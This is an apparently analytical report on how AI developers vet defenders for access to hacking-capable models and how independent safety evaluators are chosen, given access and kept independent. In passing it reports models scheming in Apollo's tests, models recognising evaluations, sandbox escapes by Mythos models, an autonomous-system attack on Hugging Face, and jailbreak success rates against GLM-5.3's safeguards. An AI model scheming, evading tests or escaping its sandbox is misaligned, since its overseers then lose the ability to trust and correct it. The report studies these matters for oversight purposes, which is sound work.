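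The 100 million figure favours vendors. An electricity company with two million customers would fall far short on its own, but a firm that makes control software for 60 such companies would pass. Choosing the firm makes sense if it can repair the software for all 60 at once. Choosing it helps less if each company has to install the repair itself and can't switch off its equipment to do so.

Anthropic didn't explain in either announcement how it had estimated the number of people affected, or why it admitted some partners that fell below 100 million. It also didn't say what its security requirements were, who made the final decision, or how many organisations it had turned down. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing company failed a test or Anthropic never considered it. This matters more because several launch partners had invested in Anthropic.

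### Trusted Access for Cyber: by application

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI now uses the programme to decide who gets what access under Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Individuals and organisations can both apply, though in February OpenAI also had an invitation-only route for researchers who needed a more permissive model.

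OpenAI describes three levels of access for the GPT-5.5 generation. Anyone could use the ordinary model for tasks such as reviewing code. Approved defenders got the same model with safeguards that interfered less, for example when they checked that a patch worked. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorised test attacks and required stronger checks. Buying OpenAI's services didn't guarantee access to it.

On the form, applicants describe their organisation, its relationship with OpenAI and how it plans to use the access, and they then go through an identity check. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more broadly. The last factor is similar to Glasswing's consideration of how many people depend on a partner, but it is vague enough that OpenAI could use it to justify almost any decision.

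OpenAI's contract requires applicants to guarantee that their answers are true and to report any changes. Only the customer's own staff may use the access, and only for authorised defensive work. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund. If somebody uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, with no upper limit. A three-person security firm without a bank's lawyers to assess that risk might reasonably decide not to take it.

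OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The first recipients were Socket and Semgrep, which check the outside code that companies build into their products, and the research firms Calif and Trail of Bits.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 participants. Eight were banks or investment firms, and five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing. So the best-known participants were much the same kind of company under either method. The methods differ among the lesser-known participants, because OpenAI has expanded its programme to thousands of users, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

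### Invitation compared with application

Glasswing selected partners mainly for their importance, while Trusted Access selects them mainly for their trustworthiness. A small firm that tests its clients' defences might be trustworthy even if nobody depends on its own software. A hospital with weak security is important but harder to trust with a model that is good at hacking.

A developer that invites partners can start with those whose fixes will protect the most people, and it has only a few partners to monitor. Taking applications also reaches people the developer would have overlooked, but an applicant could be a criminal with a convincing website, so the developer has to check documents instead of relying on reputation.

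Inviting partners also couldn't expand access fast enough. In June Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners, which is roughly one in a thousand even if only 200,000 needed the tools.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams looser safeguards on weaker models. The new programme takes applications for three tiers, as Anthropic explains:

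| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity, description of the work, basic security controls | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations | Proof of professional testing work, stricter security, background checks on staff | Two weeks |
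| Specialized | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, joint review with the US government | None |

An organisation only has to attest that it has the required security controls. An individual has to show a passport or similar document and may also have to take a live selfie. Applicants Anthropic rejects can try again after seven days.

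Members of every tier can use the same models, but the safeguards block different things in each tier. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports Anthropic's results on a test of multi-stage attacks. The safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions in this tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise relies heavily on having picked an honest and careful firm.

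A testing firm can qualify for consideration with one recent credit for a publicly recorded flaw. Such a credit used to be good evidence of skill, but it may not be enough now, because newcomers have earned most of these credits in 2026. A professional accreditation is probably better evidence.

Anthropic moved Glasswing's existing members into the Specialized tier. This is an odd fit, because Anthropic had chosen them for the importance of their own software, and it now advises most operators of critical infrastructure that Defense Access is enough. As a result, the companies it invited first still have the fewest restrictions, while newcomers have to show what work they can't do in the tier below.

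Anthropic also lets a security firm apply to use the models on behalf of its clients, if the firm's staff review the results and the clients never use the model directly. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access prohibit this. Anthropic's approach should suit a small water company better, since such a company may have nobody who could use the model.

### What the partners found

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

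Anthropic and the partners counted the flaws themselves, and they couldn't publish most of them without helping attackers. Security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that this left the public with little more than "trust us". He also found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch.

In a separate count, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Six independent security firms, helped in a few cases by Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were high or critical. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but more than a third of the flaws checked were either less serious than it had rated them or not real.

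Anthropic later published a much larger number for the partners, at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The number came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

The number of flaws patched matters more for protection, and Todd reports that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed that number. This isn't encouraging, because a partner that had fixed nearly everything would have good reason to say so. But a company may also withhold the number to avoid drawing attention to the flaws it still has.

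### Why patching became the limit

There are better figures for open-source software. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic's explanation was that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle.

Fixes still lag far behind findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

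VulnCheck, which sells tools for deciding which flaws to repair first, calls this damning. That seems too harsh, because many of the findings are candidates that nobody has confirmed or reported, and a maintainer can't fix a flaw without knowing about it. The ledger also seems out of date. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. By the end of November, Anthropic was counting 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and 629 confirmed patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). About one in eight of those flaws had a confirmed patch, compared with one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported by May.

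The delay starts before a maintainer learns of a flaw. Anthropic or a security firm first has to reproduce the flaw, reassess how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. In May, Anthropic still had 827 confirmed flaws to report. VulnCheck calculated in June that the company would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its pace up to then. Once a serious flaw is reported, a maintainer takes about two weeks on average to patch it, and users still have to install the patch.

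Companies that repair their own code can skip much of this. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests many organisations could have improved their security considerably without getting into Glasswing.

Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have repaired the worst of them in time, but the number alone isn't enough to tell which. Attackers also consider more than whether a flaw exists, such as whether they can reach the system and whether it is worth the effort.

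When it launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It now offers its engineers as well as its models to help secure critical infrastructure. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) lists eleven firms that will contribute expertise, including Dragos and Rockwell Automation, which know industrial equipment well. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to learn what works.

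For open-source projects, Anthropic launched a free scanner that sends maintainers findings without human review. Maintainers have to opt in, and some had asked for everything the model found. They get reports sooner but have to filter out the mistakes themselves. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19, judged six to be minor, and not yet assessed the other nine.

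Maintainers will soon have less time to fix flaws as well. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's usual wait before making a flaw public from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. Anthropic argues that a flaw no longer stays secret for 90 days, because other models find it too. VulnCheck's figures support this, with duplicates in the ledger rising from two in early September to 1,670 in early November.

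The shorter wait makes sense if attackers are finding the same flaws, but it makes early access more valuable to maintainers. Those with a strong model can check their own code before the wait begins. Anthropic will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and will include a patch or workaround with its reports when it can.

### Did rivals catch up in 6 to 12 months?

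On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos Preview sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. By 23 June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was already beating Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, on key security benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

OpenAI restricted that model too, so it didn't end the defenders' head start. The Chinese company Z.ai did more to end it with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then let anyone download the weights.

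If Z.ai kept to its schedule, Glasswing's first partners had a head start of about 20 weeks over anyone who relied on GLM-5.3. Those invited in June had at most 12 weeks, which is less time than vendors have typically needed to fix a flaw that an outsider reports. So many of the June partners were probably still working on their first repairs when the weights came out.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concludes that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also assessed the model and found it the most capable open model for cyber tasks.

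Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended open access by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed developers shouldn't control them. Anyone who has the weights can use GLM-5.3 without applying for access, but that includes attackers.

Government testers had already seen the gap narrowing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly found that model's hacking ability in June to be level with that of a Claude model from February.

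Some critics doubt that Mythos Preview was ever that far ahead. Schneier denies that it finds flaws better than other models, and the security firm Aisle claimed in June that its own system was doing better in several tests. But in AISI's testing, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated multi-step attacks. Its lead may have been clearer in carrying out long attacks than in finding individual flaws. If so, defenders who missed out on Glasswing lost less than the publicity suggested.

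According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the weights had been out for little more than a month and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

The first rivals thus appeared sooner than Anthropic expected. It is less clear whether "many" companies have caught up. OpenAI and Z.ai evidently have, and Google thought Gemini 4 Carbon was capable enough to give to security defenders first.

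### What is still restricted in December 2026

Anthropic still limits its Mythos models to vetted users. It released the latest, Mythos 5.2, in November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model is better at finding flaws and less prone to break out of test environments. All three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program include it, so an independent researcher who passes the identity check and gets Defense Access can use it for some security work. In April, only organisations Anthropic had picked could use Mythos Preview.

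OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale for hacking ability, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). OpenAI limited the general version to defensive uses and planned to release the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full capabilities at first.

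OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised model that defenders have also been able to apply for through Daybreak since 5 November. OpenAI trained it to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Staying within those limits addresses a risk that vetting can't remove, since an honest user's model might still attack a system the user never meant to test.

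Passing these checks doesn't unlock a model's abilities in biology, because Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in every tier, even for a team it trusts to test a power grid. A biology programme would need different evidence, because a record of finding software flaws doesn't show that somebody can work safely with a virus. A head start might also achieve less in biology, because a software company can send out a repair within weeks, while developing a vaccine and giving it to enough people takes much longer.

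## How are outside evaluators chosen, and how independent are they?

Developers vet defenders mainly to make sure they won't misuse a model. An outside evaluator has to pass similar checks, but must also be free to tell the public that the model is unsafe, perhaps in the week the developer hoped to start selling it. The developer usually picks the evaluator from a handful of organisations and decides what it can see. Evaluators have still published some sharp criticism, but they have had more trouble getting enough time and information to reach firm conclusions.

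### What an evaluator needs that a customer doesn't

Finding the worst a model can do, which is an evaluator's aim, takes longer than finding out whether it does a job well, which is what a customer wants to know. One tester told the Financial Times in April 2025 that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

An evaluator also needs a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If a model refuses to help make a virus more dangerous, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could help without it. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) versions of its models that would comply with harmful requests, and let it examine prototypes of new safeguards. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

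Some evidence never reaches customers. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this can reveal that a model has noticed it is in a test. Apollo Research received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before release. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model wrote so frequently about seeming to be in a test that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without a lot more work.

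Internal documents also help outside evaluators. For its 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR had access to a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of an earlier report (METR, 2026).

Finally, an evaluator needs the right to publish, which can conflict with the secrecy around an unreleased model. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

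### How the main evaluators got access

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside a small research non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who founded the team, had worked at OpenAI. The team tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude and published its findings in March 2023. OpenAI didn't let the team train GPT-4 further or test the final version.

Since then METR has depended heavily on developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone could download those models, so METR could evaluate them without the developers' cooperation.

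Apollo Research started in London in 2023 to study scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer or users. Its *Scheming research* describes a December 2024 test of six frontier models, several of which schemed when Apollo strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. By then, OpenAI had named Apollo and METR as outside testers of GPT-4o. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and published the advice.

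AISI got its access through politics, when leading developers agreed at a British government summit in November 2023 to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of those developers hadn't yet done so. The US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

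The institutes have skills that a developer may lack. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Governments also have powers that a non-profit lacks, such as the US government's voluntary 30-day review for models with dangerous hacking abilities.

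### How long they get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release, while some people testing o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. METR, which also tested o3, wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more thorough testing might find greater abilities.

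Another complaint in the report was that testers often worked on unfinished versions. OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) partly address this. OpenAI said that o3's outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and both government institutes, had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates. The answer doesn't specify how many days they had with the final candidates.

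The periods on record vary a great deal:

| Test | Evaluator | Time | What the evaluator used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | About a week | An earlier checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo and AISI | Less than a week | Pre-release versions |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Apollo | Less than two weeks | Early checkpoints |
| AI agents inside four companies, February to March 2026 | METR | Four weeks | The companies' most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought |
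| OpenAI's alignment tests, from December 2026 | Transluce | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Scheming at OpenAI, from late 2026 | Apollo | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints and records |

The studies with the three longest periods didn't have to finish before a launch, so the extra time didn't lose the developers any sales.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR found that, with a few exceptions it noted, the companies had kept nothing out of the public report that mattered to its conclusions. So a developer can sometimes allow both fairly deep access and a fairly open report.

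### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a model just before release also comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model may do harm inside the company long before the public gets it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. How well staff watch the model also matters. Apollo's main example, which became public in the summer of 2026, is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the Hugging Face website. The problem arose too early in development for any test of a final version to catch it.

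That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving "employee-like access" to evaluators embedded in its offices. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories it defined beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

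This was an improvement for METR. A few days later it published a review, written under older terms, of an Anthropic risk report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

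OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations:

- **Apollo** is sending six people for four months to find out whether models work covertly against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
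- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's tests detect things like deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

OpenAI's terms for Transluce are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for more access. It can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which are the ones that can do harm before release. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the unredacted findings, so directors could learn of a danger that the public wouldn't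 hear about.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This might well discourage employees from raising safety concerns with the evaluators.

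Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed all four choices and was glad OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he concluded that the scheme didn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce's account of its own access makes that conclusion hard to dispute.

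By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disputing the scope of their pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). When the pilot began, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) listed four subjects: training, evaluations, internal use, and whether Apollo could detect suspicious reasoning. OpenAI had divided the work into two stages and specified Apollo's access only for the first, which may have caused the misunderstanding. If Meinke is right, Apollo can't answer most of the questions the pilot was meant to address.

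The public knows about the dispute because Apollo insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. This right does very little harm to a developer that behaves well, and it lets outsiders discount a reassuring report from an evaluator who couldn't see much.

### What deeper access produced

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first big report from the new arrangement with Anthropic. The report assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, which matters because very fast progress could outrun the company's safety work. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

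For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the set categories in its October announcement. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible for a report about how to do AI research quickly. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check which interpretation is right, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

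When embedded evaluators look deeper, more of their evidence is secret, so readers have to rely more on the evaluators' reputation to judge their conclusions.

### How far can the public trust them?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, and Gyges thinks METR's reputation is not enough to rely on. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

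The last two points seem strongest. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, apart from its leaders. Six people are now inside Anthropic, while others have to study OpenAI. Anthropic compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank, whereas METR can publish a critical report or leave.

METR's published work doesn't read like that of a captured auditor, though the social ties are a fair worry. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with leading or coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. Saying that a model Anthropic badly wanted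 to release was too dangerous would be harder for METR, and would tell us more about its independence.

Money is the more familiar threat to independence, and METR has guarded against it fairly thoroughly. It relies mainly on donations, takes no payment from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include AISI, and METR also earns a little from technical work for the European AI Office. However, it uses a large amount of free access from the companies, which it would struggle to replace. Transluce isn't taking payment for the OpenAI pilot either, though OpenAI pays for the computing.

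Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it probably meets this standard, but it is also Anthropic's commercial partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Because Accenture sells its clients help with Claude, it has some incentive not to find serious risks in the model.

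Goodfire's position at OpenAI is even more awkward. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work closely resembles contracting. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that might receive a better offer isn't in the same position as a non-profit. It would make sense to describe Goodfire as a technical partner and call only the other three "independent".

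An evaluator's wish to be invited back is the hardest threat to its independence to remove. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be negotiating the second assessment while writing its report on the first. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI declined, and it can take disputes to the board's safety committee. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods, but none of these measures requires OpenAI to invite back an evaluator that criticized it.

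One remedy would be for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the evaluators. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### FrontierMath

An evaluator can also lose trust by disclosing a financial tie too late. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, launched FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed this only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying, and the arrangement became a public controversy in January 2025.

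OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see all the questions and 250 of the solutions. Epoch kept back the other 50 solutions to check for cheating. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch also said that its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's score was for a different version of the model, with more computing power and possibly a different set of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But an outsider comparing the two scores had to consider cheating, and would have had much less reason to if there had been a sentence of disclosure in November and a proper written agreement.

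### Testers whom nobody invited

Outsiders can avoid most of these conflicts by testing a model without the developer's permission. But they risk losing their accounts or being sued, because the tests they need to run, such as trying to get a model to write malicious code, often break the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections. Developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and would let independent reviewers, such as universities, vouch for researchers whose accounts should stay open. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

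Longpre and colleagues argue that this is needed even when a developer runs its own access programme for researchers, because such programmes let the company choose its own critics. In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which calls for standard reports of AI flaws and a way to send them to every developer whose models might share the flaw, much as security researchers do with software. But uninvited testers mostly find problems after release, because they don't have access to the model before then.

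### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on choosing evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the code must have qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm, in addition to testing the models themselves. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, maintain suitable security, and commit to protecting confidential business information. The developer must give them enough access, information and time. For most risks, the code treats 20 business days as a sign that a testing team has enough time, which is several times as long as Apollo and AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

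There are two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the full process. It can also go ahead without them if it started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

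After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to study the model, and must publish their criteria for choosing them. They can't take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These rules are close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, at least for evaluators the developer has accepted.

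A public call could bring in evaluators from outside the small group that developers already know. But the code offers the call only as an example of a reasonable search, and the developer judges who is qualified. A company could write a very narrow call, barely publicise it, find nobody in the 20 days, and test the model alone.

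## Who decides when the government takes part?

Under the EU code, a developer still chooses its own evaluators. In the United States, the government began taking part in choosing early partners in June 2026. Officially, developers still decide who gets a new model, and working with the government is voluntary. But that month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, then let it restore access to one of them for a list of approved organisations. On the same day, OpenAI released its newest model to about 20 partners that officials had approved. The government later wrote rules but has kept them secret, so outsiders can't tell how free a developer is to refuse.

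### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified way to test how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for developers of models that hack well. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models pass the threshold to count as covered frontier models. Officials can share the test results with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate.

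According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the framework should let a developer:

- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered
- give federal agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- work with the government to select those partners

The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, although news reports often describe this period as a review before public release. If those partners then have early access for two months, the public could wait three months from the day agencies first see the model. The order sets no limit on the partners' stage. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the order also leaves "trusted partners" undefined. Their access is supposed to promote secure innovation and protect critical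 infrastructure, but almost any large technology company could claim to serve those goals.

The order also has no rule for settling disagreements. If a developer wants to include a company and officials object, the order only calls for the two sides to collaborate. Formally, the developer is in the stronger position, because another clause rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or permits. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the president couldn't have imposed licensing by order without a law authorizing it, and that courts would soon have stopped any attempt.

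The clause limits only its own section of the order, though, and doesn't affect the government's powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that officials keep off a partner list can't use the order to challenge them.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days instead of the final 30, and that some in the industry wanted 14. A longer wait hurts defenders because attackers keep working while agencies study a model. In the earlier worked example, a vendor that got a model on day 0 had protected 97% of its users by day 180, when attackers caught up. If agencies had the model to themselves first, that figure would fall to 96% after a 14-day wait, 94% after 30 days and 75% after 90. A 30-day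 wait would hurt the vendor that joined on day 120 more, because it would ship its fix on the day attackers caught up instead of having already protected half its users.

The large laboratories had their own reasons to go along. In May, sources at several of them said they wanted to get defensive tools to defenders faster and to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

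### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

A harsher step came ten days after the order, before the tests or the framework were ready. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

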